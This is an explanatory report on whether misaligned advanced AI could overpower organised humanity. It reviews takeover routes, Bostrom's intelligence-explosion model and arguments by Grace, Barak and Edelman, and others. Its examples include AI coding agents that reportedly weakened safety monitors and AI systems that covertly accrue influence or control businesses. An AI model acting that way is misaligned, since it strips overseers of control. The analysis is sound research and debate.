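# Would Advanced AI Outmatch Humanity as a Whole? Doubts and Replies Among AI Safety Researchers

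## What the catastrophe argument assumes about AI and human power

AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Many take seriously the possibility of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In the classic argument for that possibility, misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended) overpowers humanity. But an AI system smarter than any single person would face armies, companies, courts, laboratories, people with powerful tools, and other AI systems. Some researchers who worry about AI have therefore asked whether it would win such a contest.

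### The argument in three steps

The argument has many versions. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, pieced one together in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) so that she could look for gaps in it. She drew on her reading and on many conversations with people who worry about AI. Her version has three steps.

1. Superhuman AI, if people build it, will probably be goal-directed: it will try to bring about particular outcomes in the world. Such systems are useful, because a user can state an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. Training may also produce goal-directed systems that nobody asked for. And a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make them consistent, which would push a weakly goal-directed system further in the same direction.
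2. The goals will probably be bad. Grace sets a severe standard for "bad": an outcome about as poor, by human lights, as an empty universe. Nobody has a reliable way to specify human values or to make training instil a chosen goal, and most goals give an AI system a reason to gather resources that humans also want.
3. Goal-directed systems with bad goals, in the numbers likely to exist, could take control of the future from humans.

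Someone can accept the first two steps and still doubt the conclusion, because an AI system with bad goals but no power can do only limited damage. This report examines the dispute over the third step, to which the goals of AI systems matter only where they affect the contest between AI and humanity.

At least one early critic provisionally accepted that step. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) broke down the argument of philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* into numbered propositions. Proposition 1 is that a system with enough of an intelligence lead over other systems will determine the fate of the world. Benthall argued only against a different premise, that an AI system could improve itself very fast.

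### Rapid destruction and gradual accrual

Grace gives two routes by which AI could take the future from humans. Either would be enough, so a doubter has to block both.

One is rapid destruction. An AI system might have overwhelming skill at designing technology and at strategic scheming, or it might acquire that skill in an intelligence explosion, a cycle in which AI improves AI. Bostrom's model of the cycle, as Benthall restates it, is a single equation:

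dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If the AI contributes to its own improvement, O grows with I, say as aI + b. If R is constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, R also rises with intelligence, say as cI + d. The growth rate then levels off at a/c, so intelligence eventually grows linearly. The AI helps improve itself in both cases, but only the first leads to an intelligence explosion. Grace likewise argues that we can't tell how fast a feedback loop runs just from knowing it exists.

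The other route is gradual. Because AI systems are more intelligent than humans, they gain power and resources more easily on average, and eventually hold most of both.

Rapid destruction usually requires a very large lead, which the AI must have before anyone can respond, while gradual accrual can work with a small one. As a hypothetical example, if AI systems held 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 10% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would hold half of the total after about 70 years. But this route requires the AI systems to keep what they earn. If the proceeds of their work go to their human owners, as Grace thinks plausible, their share might not rise at all, however clever they are.

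Evidence against one route therefore may not weaken the case for the other. Slow progress in AI would make a sudden victory unlikely but do little to prevent a slow one. Laws that stop AI systems from owning property would hinder accrual but would not protect against an engineered plague.

Rapid destruction might also be possible without AI being far ahead of humanity. Grace allows that minds only slightly better than ours might come up with highly destructive ideas. In that case, AI would not have to be better than humanity at much, as long as attack was far easier than defence. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes a related argument that the main danger lies in the power superintelligence will confer and in lower barriers to building dangerous technologies, rather than in AI escaping control. If he is right, a proof that organised humanity would defeat a rogue AI would be only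 partly reassuring, because a human with the same knowledge could cause the destruction.

### Individual, collective and superhuman ability

"Superhuman" can mean better than an individual person or better than people together, and the third step of the argument looks very different depending on which is meant. Grace's footnote defines it by comparison with an individual, as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so "somewhat superhuman AI" is a fair name for such systems. "Collective humanity" here means people as organised by states, firms and research fields, together with their accumulated knowledge, their tools and the AI systems that work for them. "Superintelligence" means AI that outperforms large organised groups of human experts on nearly all tasks, unless an author sets a lower bar.

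Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly outperforming the best current human minds across many general domains, which is a lower bar than outperforming humanity as a whole. When he described how AI might develop, however, he used separate baselines for individual and collective ability. The first was the ability of a representative adult with modern information sources, and the second, the "civilization baseline", was the combined intellectual capability of humanity. He placed "strong superintelligence" far above both. Shorter statements of the argument tend to omit this distinction. *The Problem*, a more recent one, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. No individual has much military capacity, so the comparison is presumably with nations, but the reader has to infer that.

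For some tasks, humanity as a whole can do no better than its best individual. Grace imagines mathematics problems graded by difficulty, where several people can solve a level-9 problem but nobody can solve a level-10 problem. Society cannot solve a level-10 problem either, so the first AI to do so narrowly surpasses both the best mathematician and humanity as a whole. Building a weapon or running an economy is different because the work of many people adds up.

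Bostrom also distinguished three forms that superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, from a reading group on the book that Grace ran in 2014, summarises them:

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. It is strongest on work that divides into parts.
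- Quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that chimpanzees cannot.

The forms are not interchangeable. In her notes, Grace gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one. She also observes that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them.

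Humanity as a whole already has much of the strength of collective superintelligence, though AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. Numbers and organisation are a real defence against AI whose advantage is also collective. They help less against AI that thinks faster, and might not help at all against AI that thinks better, since Bostrom thought that some problems could defeat any number of unaided humans. How much this last possibility supports the third step depends on whether such problems decide conflicts, and examples are hard to find.

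### Decisive strategic advantage

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* credits Bostrom with coining the term "decisive strategic advantage" and quotes his definition of it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". The advantage required depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner also has to withstand later attacks.

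A modest head start could grow into such an advantage if progress speeds up. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its nearest rival's AI starts to drive most of its own improvement.

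Without that acceleration, the estimates are less favorable to a single project. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants considered an estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought the team could succeed with less, since it might be enough to control a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or to steal wealth faster than the world economy grows. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also doubted that AI would be better suited to theft than to production. He agreed that very fast changes in capability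 would probably bring a decisive advantage, especially if they came as a surprise, but without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

AI may not need to dominate humanity to cause a catastrophe. A "major strategic advantage" takes less power than domination, enough to do catastrophic harm to society but not to guarantee control.

### The critics of 2022

Grace finds gaps in all three steps. On the third, she doubts, among other things, that individual intelligence is the source of human power and that AI agents would far outclass people using AI tools. Her best guess, however, is that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. She concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

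Grace still worries, though. In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she said she had last estimated the chance of the world being destroyed at roughly 19%, and that her estimate might have risen since, perhaps out of "visceral fear". She considered none of her counterarguments decisive. She also suspected that she had been assuming people would be more sensible than they are. Before COVID-19, for example, she would have expected everyone to wear good masks almost at once, but some people took years.

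Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student there, published their own doubts the same year in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They reject the label of AI sceptics. They expect AI to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific discovery over the next few decades, and they expect people to use it for war and manipulation. For the sake of argument, they even assume a unified system that far outperforms all of today's humans across many fields. They argue that this would not settle whether AI takes over, because the system would face future humans with powerful AI of their own for engineering, analysis and defence. Its remaining advantage would have to come from long-term strategy, where they expect extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns. They predict that conflict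 and competition will continue, with advanced technology on every side and no one system dominating the rest. They claim only that this is more likely true than false.

The two critiques are therefore open to different replies. Several of Grace's objections are strongest if AI is only somewhat superhuman, and they weaken somewhat as it becomes more capable. Barak and Edelman already concede very high capability, so an opponent must instead show that intelligence gives an advantage in long-range planning, or that humans will not close the gap by using AI tools. They are also less sure than Bostrom what the most capable AI would look like. They compare speed superintelligence to a faster processor and collective superintelligence to more processors running in parallel, but call quality superintelligence "not well defined".

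Much of AI safety research, they observe, concentrates on giving AI the right goals because researchers expect AI to be too powerful for prevention or deterrence to work. If the third step is weak, then secure computer systems and credible penalties are more valuable than those researchers have assumed. Barak has kept to this position. His *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), which he deliberately wrote without hedges, claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

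### Three separate questions

People who disagree about the third step are often answering different questions, partly because they compare AI with different things. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* objects that there is no such thing as "human level", because people differ enormously at any given kind of cognitive work and intelligence has many dimensions. OpenAI's comparison has also changed. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had talked about superintelligence as AI more intelligent than all humans put together. By April 2026, its policy report was describing systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI assistance, according to a brief news item by Tiwari (2026), *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*. An AI could outperform the smartest humans using AI long before it was more intelligent than all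 humans put together. It could also have serious weaknesses while outperforming the smartest humans at some of the hardest intellectual competitions, as OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says current systems do.

How far AI can surpass whatever opposes it is a separate question, and the answer depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Headroom varies from large to almost none across tasks, so an average over all tasks would be a poor guide to the few that decide conflicts.

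The argument also depends on how far AI would have to exceed humanity to cause a catastrophe. Grace considers this in terms of cognitive labour, the total amount of thinking work that people and machines do. AI systems that were together slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems that matched a million present-day human civilisations probably could. The range between those two cases is vast, and the outcome also depends on how much of the labour the AI systems direct at their own ends. In the interview, Grace gave the example of misaligned systems that must do what humans want in order to keep running. Most of their thinking would go into the work their users had asked for, and only the remainder into taking power.

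## Individual intelligence and the power of societies

Grace disputes the argument, common in introductions to AI risk, that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so a still more intelligent machine would presumably dominate humans. She thinks this argument mistakes the source of human power. If she is right, a machine could be smarter than any living person and still be less powerful than human society.

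### Grace's argument, premise by premise

Her case runs roughly as follows.

1. A modern person's power comes mostly from discoveries that other people made, shared and saved up over generations, and from coordination with other people.
2. Among people with access to the same discoveries, differences in intelligence make little difference to power.
3. An AI system with human-level intelligence and no connection to a society would therefore have almost no power.
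4. A somewhat superhuman AI that does have such a connection would contribute more than a human genius, but far less than the whole society.
5. It would therefore gain influence mainly by taking part in the economy, on terms that humans largely set.

For the first premise, Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Almost none of the intelligence that produced these things was Bob's. He also has banks and instant messaging to help him coordinate with strangers, whereas Alice had at best an occasional gathering of several tribes.

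Grace needs the second premise because intelligence might still bring great power to people who start with the same technology. She thinks it doesn't, since geniuses today live much like everyone else. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of Alice and Bob, because a comfortable life is not the same as power and most geniuses don't spend their lives seeking it.

The third premise follows from the first. Grace says that human-level intelligence without a culture would achieve "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

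On the fourth, she thinks people confuse what a human can do with what a human society can do. A new weapon sometimes takes 100,000 people several years to make, so she sees no reason to expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to make a better one. Building the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project took about that many people several years, even with von Neumann's help. Someone twice as smart as anybody else would earn a larger share of the technology that everybody can buy, rather than have technology twice as good.

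Barak and Edelman reach a similar view from the history of science. They argue that Newton's advantage over Archimedes came from having more earlier work to build on, not from being smarter. They credit the scientific revolution with raising economic output about 10,000-fold, although human brains stayed the same. In their view, individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck on human achievement since language developed, though they allow that Newton's brilliance may have been crucial to the speed of the scientific revolution. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) goes further and argues that an innovation does not need a specific inventor, just as a thought does not need a specific neuron.

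Barak and Edelman also draw an analogy with computing. A cellular automaton is a grid of very simple units, each of which follows a fixed rule and remembers almost nothing. With enough units, some automata can carry out any computation that a computer can. Once a system crosses that threshold, its total resources limit what it can compute, and the complexity of each unit no longer matters. Barak and Edelman suggest that humanity has crossed a similar threshold, and that the case for AI takeover requires a second one, which would put AI as far above humans as humans are above other animals. But two machines that can run the same computations may differ enormously in speed, and in a conflict the slower one could lose.

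### Why humans dominate chimpanzees

Researchers on human evolution have a similar dispute. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that humans are probably smarter than chimpanzees, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but deny that this is enough to explain humanity's success. Even the simplest foraging societies depend on tools and local knowledge that no individual could work out in a lifetime.

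One of their cases is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which set out in 1845 with a select crew, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". The sailors were as intelligent as the Netsilik and had two years to learn how to live there, but they failed. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island in 1903 and 1904, he asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived.

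Knowledge can also disappear from a society. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older, more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. For about forty years the survivors had no kayaks, fish spears, or bows and arrows. They remembered these tools but could not recreate them, and their numbers fell. When other Inuit arrived around 1862 and showed them how to make the tools, they took them up again at once.

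Intelligence stays roughly constant across these cases while knowledge varies, so they are better evidence about the source of human power than any comparison with chimpanzees, which differ from humans in both. But Amundsen's success is also a reason not to take too much comfort from the argument. He learned what he needed in two winters from people who already had a thousand years of technique, and an AI system with good access to human knowledge might catch up just as easily.

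Culture also depends on intelligence. Boyd and colleagues describe a model in which individuals either learn for themselves or imitate others, which takes less effort. Imitators do well at first and multiply. But as they multiply, more of them copy other imitators, so their information becomes older and, in a changing environment, less accurate. Imitation spreads until this loss of accuracy cancels the benefit of the saved effort, and the population is then no better adapted than one in which nobody imitates. Culture makes a population more capable only if people improve what they pass on, by copying selectively from the most successful or by adding small refinements.

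In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker (2010) gives reasoning a much larger role. Other species evolve their defences over many generations, while humans can invent a trap, a weapon or a way to remove a plant's poison within a lifetime. He notes that prehistoric humans are thought to have driven many large animals extinct whenever they entered a new ecosystem. He also credits language and cooperation, which he thinks evolved together with practical knowledge, each making the other two more valuable.

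Pinker's mechanism is the best support for the chimpanzee analogy. If an AI system could devise new attacks much faster than human institutions could adapt, humans might be in the position of those large animals. But unlike mammoths, humans can reason about a new threat and respond within their own lifetimes. For the analogy to hold, AI would therefore need not just to be smarter than a person but to have a very large advantage in speed or foresight.

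Experiments have not settled how much of the gap between humans and apes is due to individual intelligence. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises a comparison by Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems and much better on social ones. This fits the cultural account, but *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* notes that some studies have found children ahead on physical tasks too. Equality at age two and a half is also weak evidence about adults, whose reasoning has had many more years to develop.

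Social learning is not unique to humans. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) reports that insects have an ability researchers had attributed only to humans. Bumblebees don't dominate the world, so this ability can't be sufficient for dominance either.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. They also object that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both treat it as "akin to a separate species", in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). If AI remains a tool, the chimpanzee analogy fails, because each advance in AI adds to human power. But the two sides disagree about whether AI will remain a tool.

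### Does a larger society know more?

If knowledge accumulates in groups, larger groups should be able to accumulate more of it. Henrich built a mathematical model of this to explain why the people of Tasmania seemed to have lost technologies after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

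Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far copies typically fall short, β measures how much they vary, and N is the number of learners. A large population has enough lucky learners to offset the losses, while a population below a critical size gradually loses the skill. The benefit grows only with the logarithm of N, so going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

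The model has had a mixed reception. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) tested it under more conservative assumptions and found that it largely held up, although a related model of the origins of modern human behaviour did not. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex toolkits.

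On the other side, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the work of earlier participants. When each person saw one earlier participant's work, flight distances improved over the generations, by about as much as they did for people who learned alone. When each saw the work of two or four, distances did not improve, perhaps because people had too much to remember. The paper also cites a review arguing that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including canoes.

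The lesson of Franklin's expedition survives this criticism, because the critics dispute the effect of a group's size, not the value of inherited knowledge. In a computer experiment reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) found that people's reasoning mattered for innovation, but groups still produced more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Groups did best when they were large and only partly connected. The paper-plane result may matter more for AI, because if limited memory stopped people from using more examples, AI systems with larger memories could get more out of the same shared knowledge.

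### Work that adds up and work that needs the best mind

How far a society outmatches an individual depends on the task. Suppose a weapons project takes 100,000 people three years, or 300,000 person-years, which is roughly the scale of the Manhattan Project. Suppose also that the work divides freely, so that only the total effort matters. An AI that does the work of 100 people would need

300,000 person-years ÷ 100 people = 3,000 years

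to finish the project alone. If it joined the human team instead, the team would finish about one day early.

On Grace's graded mathematics problems, by contrast, extra people don't help. The first AI to solve a problem that the best mathematician can't solve surpasses all of humanity, even if only one copy exists and it works no faster than a person.

Real projects combine the two kinds of work. Grace suggests that the Manhattan Project might have taken twice as many person-years without certain people, who were more likely to be managing it than doing the science. On the figures above, those few people would have saved 300,000 person-years. A simple headcount does not easily account for such a large saving, which suggests that an AI somewhat better than the best managers could make a big difference to a project while doing very little of the work. Grace accepts that a somewhat superhuman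 AI could make "a large dent" in the effort a particular research project needs, but she doubts that it could make humans obsolete across many projects.

Her argument is weakest where a dangerous technology depends on one very difficult idea that a few people could then put into practice. Humanity's numbers would offer little protection in that case. The argument is stronger for most weapons, because they also need materials, factories and testing.

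It also has less force as AI becomes more capable. An AI that did the work of 10,000 people would finish the imaginary project in 30 years, and one that did the work of 100,000 would match the original team. Many copies of a weaker system could do the same amount of work. The AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein made this general point in reply to Grace. They are less interested in whether somewhat superhuman AI could overpower humanity than in whether people would stop at that level. They expect people to keep building more capable systems, because some things people want, such as preventing all diseases, may be harder than overpowering humanity. Competition also encourages this, because a system good enough to win an election may not be good enough once the other party has one too.

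### What AI can learn from society, and what society lets it do

Grace concedes a lot by guessing that AI systems will absorb knowledge and coordinate better than people do. If so, they would be in an even stronger position than the usual argument suggests, and the argument's mistake about individual intelligence might make little difference to its conclusion. A human student takes years to learn part of what a teacher knows, while a copy of a trained AI system has everything the original learned. If humans came to dominate chimpanzees because they were better at passing on knowledge, AI may be able to dominate humans in the same way.

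But some knowledge is not written down. People pick up habits and customs from one another, and a factory contains the work of engineers whose reasoning its owner may never have seen. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) repeats an example from Henrich. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and long leaching and toasting make it safe. Small amounts of cyanide cannot be tasted but cause serious harm over time, so a clever cook who trusted her own judgment might skip necessary steps. An AI system could make similar mistakes if it had only read about a practice. Grace expects that AI systems will be able to learn from people and objects as well as from text, if humans give them the same opportunities.

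The fifth premise depends on that proviso. A person's power varies enormously with whether anyone employs, pays or listens to them, and with whether they are an ordinary citizen or a president. These are differences in affordances, meaning the rights, access, money and positions that let an agent act on its abilities. If an AI system designs a profitable drug and a company owns the system, the company gets the patent and the profit. If the system instead works under contract and has its own bank account, it can save its fees and use them to rent computers or hire people. If it manages a business for an inattentive owner, it may decide how to spend the profits even though it owns nothing.

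Grace finds the first arrangement plausible, because AI systems will generally not need wages to motivate them. Their work would then add to the technology that everyone can use. She sees no more reason for a moderately superhuman system to build up a private stock of technology than for a household to do so instead of selling its labour. But she notes that an unpaid system could gain influence by writing advertisements that satisfy the client and also slightly advance its own goals.

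The third arrangement is a problem for Grace's argument, because legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. An owner who cannot follow what the manager is doing may have little power over the business. The protection she describes therefore depends on humans continuing to supervise AI systems and limit their access, and owners may have commercial reasons to do less of both.

### The parallel with corporations

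Grace argues that if exceeding an individual's abilities were enough to make a goal-directed system dangerous, corporations should already have taken over. She restates the whole case for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humans want. A corporation that cared only about revenue might serve its owners well for a while and then harm society once it had enough influence. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. Yet people do not generally regard them as a threat to human existence.

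One obvious objection to the comparison is that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them to some extent. Another is that corporations may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace replies that the argument about AI should then mention these properties and show that AI lacks the same limits.

Jenner and Treutlein reply that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. It employs only a small fraction of all people, and its employees have partly different goals and lose a great deal to poor coordination. AI systems, they argue, could scale much further. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, made a similar reply. He wrote that humans cannot combine into superintelligent companies, and that if they could, people would need to give those companies the right values too.

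These replies identify a relevant difference between corporations and AI, so the case of corporations does not refute the argument about AI. But if they are right, being smarter than any individual is not enough to make a system dangerous. A company of 100,000 people already exceeds any individual in most kinds of work, and Jenner and Treutlein think it is safe because it cannot grow or coordinate well enough. An AI system with the same limits would be safe for the same reason, however intelligent it was. Some of Grace's readers also pointed out that corporations are building advanced AI. If that AI causes a catastrophe, the people who worried about corporations will have been partly right.

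## Comparing AI with people who also have AI

Grace calls human-level capability a moving target because societies pass on tools as well as knowledge, and those tools now include AI systems. An AI agent that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people keep getting tools that match each new ability of AI agents, the agents may never have an overwhelming lead at the tasks that matter.

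Grace claims only that the gap between AI agents and people with tools might be small, not that people with tools would outperform the agents. If the gap were small, AI systems would gain power slowly, and people could counteract the trend, for example by subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at an economic disadvantage.

But better tools may not help both sides equally. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that faster computers benefit people but benefit AI systems disproportionately. With more computing power, an AI system can think faster, hold more in memory and take in several books within seconds, while a person with a better tool still reads and thinks at the same speed. Where the person is the slowest part of the process, better AI could widen the gap even though everyone has access to it.

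### An agent and a person with the same tool

Grace lists three advantages that an AI agent might still have over a person with an AI tool, even if the agent and the tool are equally good at a task and differ only in who chooses the steps.

1. The equivalent tool might not exist. Perhaps nobody can train a system to that level of ability without producing an agent.
2. The agent knows the final goal, so it can make every small choice along the way serve that goal. A tool that handles one part of a larger job lacks this information.
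3. People use their own mental abilities more smoothly than they use tools. Someone who can multiply quickly in their head will do it more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

Grace is unsure whether the first two matter much. She thinks the third matters mostly for brief, fast and unimportant tasks. For example, quick mental arithmetic might help someone buy cheaper groceries, but it gives little advantage in a large financial decision, where it is worth getting out a calculator. If she is right, people with tool AI could do most large one-off tasks, such as advanced science, while agents would have a substantial advantage in rapid interaction with humans and in fast-changing strategic situations.

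That last exception matters a lot for takeover, because battles and cyberattacks are fast-changing strategic situations. A person who has to consult a tool before each move could lose to an agent with the same abilities.

### Would anyone trust the agent?

Grace also thinks AI agents have a serious disadvantage as employees because people do not understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. A slightly misaligned system is worth less because it does the job slightly wrong. Even a perfectly aligned system is a risk for an employer who cannot verify that it is aligned.

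As a hypothetical example, suppose a person with AI tools does work worth $100,000 to a company. An agent would do work worth $110,000, but the company sees a 1% chance that the agent will do something that costs it $2 million. The agent's expected value is then

$110,000 − 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $90,000

and the company should choose the person. If the agent's work were worth $150,000, its expected value would be $130,000, and the company should choose the agent despite the risk. Grace accepts that agents could be useful enough for employers to take this gamble, so distrust protects people only where the agent's advantage is modest. The company's calculation also leaves out any harm to outsiders. Grace expects businesses to use AI that is more agentic than is good for society, for this reason.

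In some fields, caution has held back complex AI for decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor describe their review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of these still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They argue that a major reason is the difficulty of testing complex models for every situation in which they will be used.

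AI companies themselves have been less cautious. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The company had moved staff into safety work after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yet the median researcher's daily agent use, valued at list prices, was 62% higher in October than in September, though a switch to more expensive models may explain some of the rise. OpenAI seems to have responded to untrustworthy agents mainly by working on safety rather than by giving the agents less to do.

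### The human chief executive and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman classify AI systems by how far ahead their goals reach. Their "short-term AI" includes both tools and systems that act for themselves, such as self-driving cars and trading programs. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Many current AI agents fit this classification better than Grace's, since they choose their own steps for hours while working on a task that a person set.

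Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control from humans only if two hypotheses are both true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second is that in several key domains, *only* AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful, so a country or company using only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. The second hypothesis is necessary because humans would have AI of their own, and if short-term AI were just as powerful in the domains that matter, a rogue AI would have no decisive advantage.

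They imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both firms can have equally good engineers, so the second firm's advantage has to come from its AI chief executive.

An AI adviser recommends a decision and explains how it would improve something measurable. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human chief executive can judge whether that makes sense. An AI chief executive might instead pursue a strategy that has no short justification. Similarly, a chess engine can sacrifice its queen because it has a reply to every possible response, and the only full explanation is the enormous tree of moves that follow. A company would have to follow such a strategy blindly until it succeeded. Barak and Edelman see little to no evidence that such strategies work in the real world,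 which they consider too unpredictable, and they doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

They also have reasons to doubt Hypothesis 2 that concern how developers build AI. One is that long-term goals are hard to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then

(1 − p)^H

If p is 1%, the system succeeds 37% of the time when H is 100, but about 0.004% when H is 1,000. A company also can't go back and redo a failed decade the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and they doubt that such training would reliably produce long-term goals. For example, an AI programmer that earns a separate reward for each task has no incentive to write a faulty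 test now so that it can score better on later tasks.

Another reason is that people may be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term system and use them for short-term work. Even without this, they could ask the system to explain its plans, and checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover.

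This part of the argument depends on the distinction between short-term and long-term work. One commenter on the essay objected that science often needs long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, when it was far from obvious that it would work. Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof. If much of science and engineering is like this, the human-led firm might fall behind in research as well as in strategy.

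The claim that loss of control requires Hypothesis 2 also depends on the human chief executive's AI staff being loyal. Barak and Edelman allow, in a footnote, that training on short tasks could accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, but they expect avoiding this to be easier than giving a long-term system the right goals. If it did happen, the AI staff might work against the chief executive, who could lose control of the firm even if AI had no advantage in that role.

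### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI, because people can use tools and "subsume other intelligences into our own". They prefer the terms "capability", meaning what a system can do, and "power", meaning the ability to modify one's environment.

On this account, the fear of losing control involves two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to intervene at the first step by preventing very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Research on giving AI the right goals addresses the second step.

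The distinction between capability and power is useful even to someone who rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion. An AI system that can design a dangerous virus, but has no laboratory and nobody willing to help it, has capability without power. People may not keep capable systems in that position. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that if a human has to approve every AI decision, the human tends to approve them without real scrutiny, or the business loses out to a less safe competitor. They have more confidence in audits, monitoring and strict limits on access.

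### A finding or a definition?

The stronger claim can be true without being reassuring. "People acting with the help of AI" could include people who hand the whole task to an AI system and accept whatever it produces. They would do exactly as well as the AI, however capable it became, so the claim would hold by definition even for an AI system that could defeat all of humanity.

In a conflict, people would not have the rogue system's help and would have to rely on whatever other systems still worked for them. If those were as capable as the rogue system, people would be in a strong position. If the rogue system were the best in the world and people had only last year's models, the fact that they could have matched it with its own help would not help them much.

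The claim is merely a matter of definition unless it says that people contribute something the AI lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a version of this, and they make predictions that could prove wrong. They accept that in chess a human can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant to most work. Where speed is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and stay in charge of the whole. They predict that AI will far outperform humans at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, and that these will not include forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

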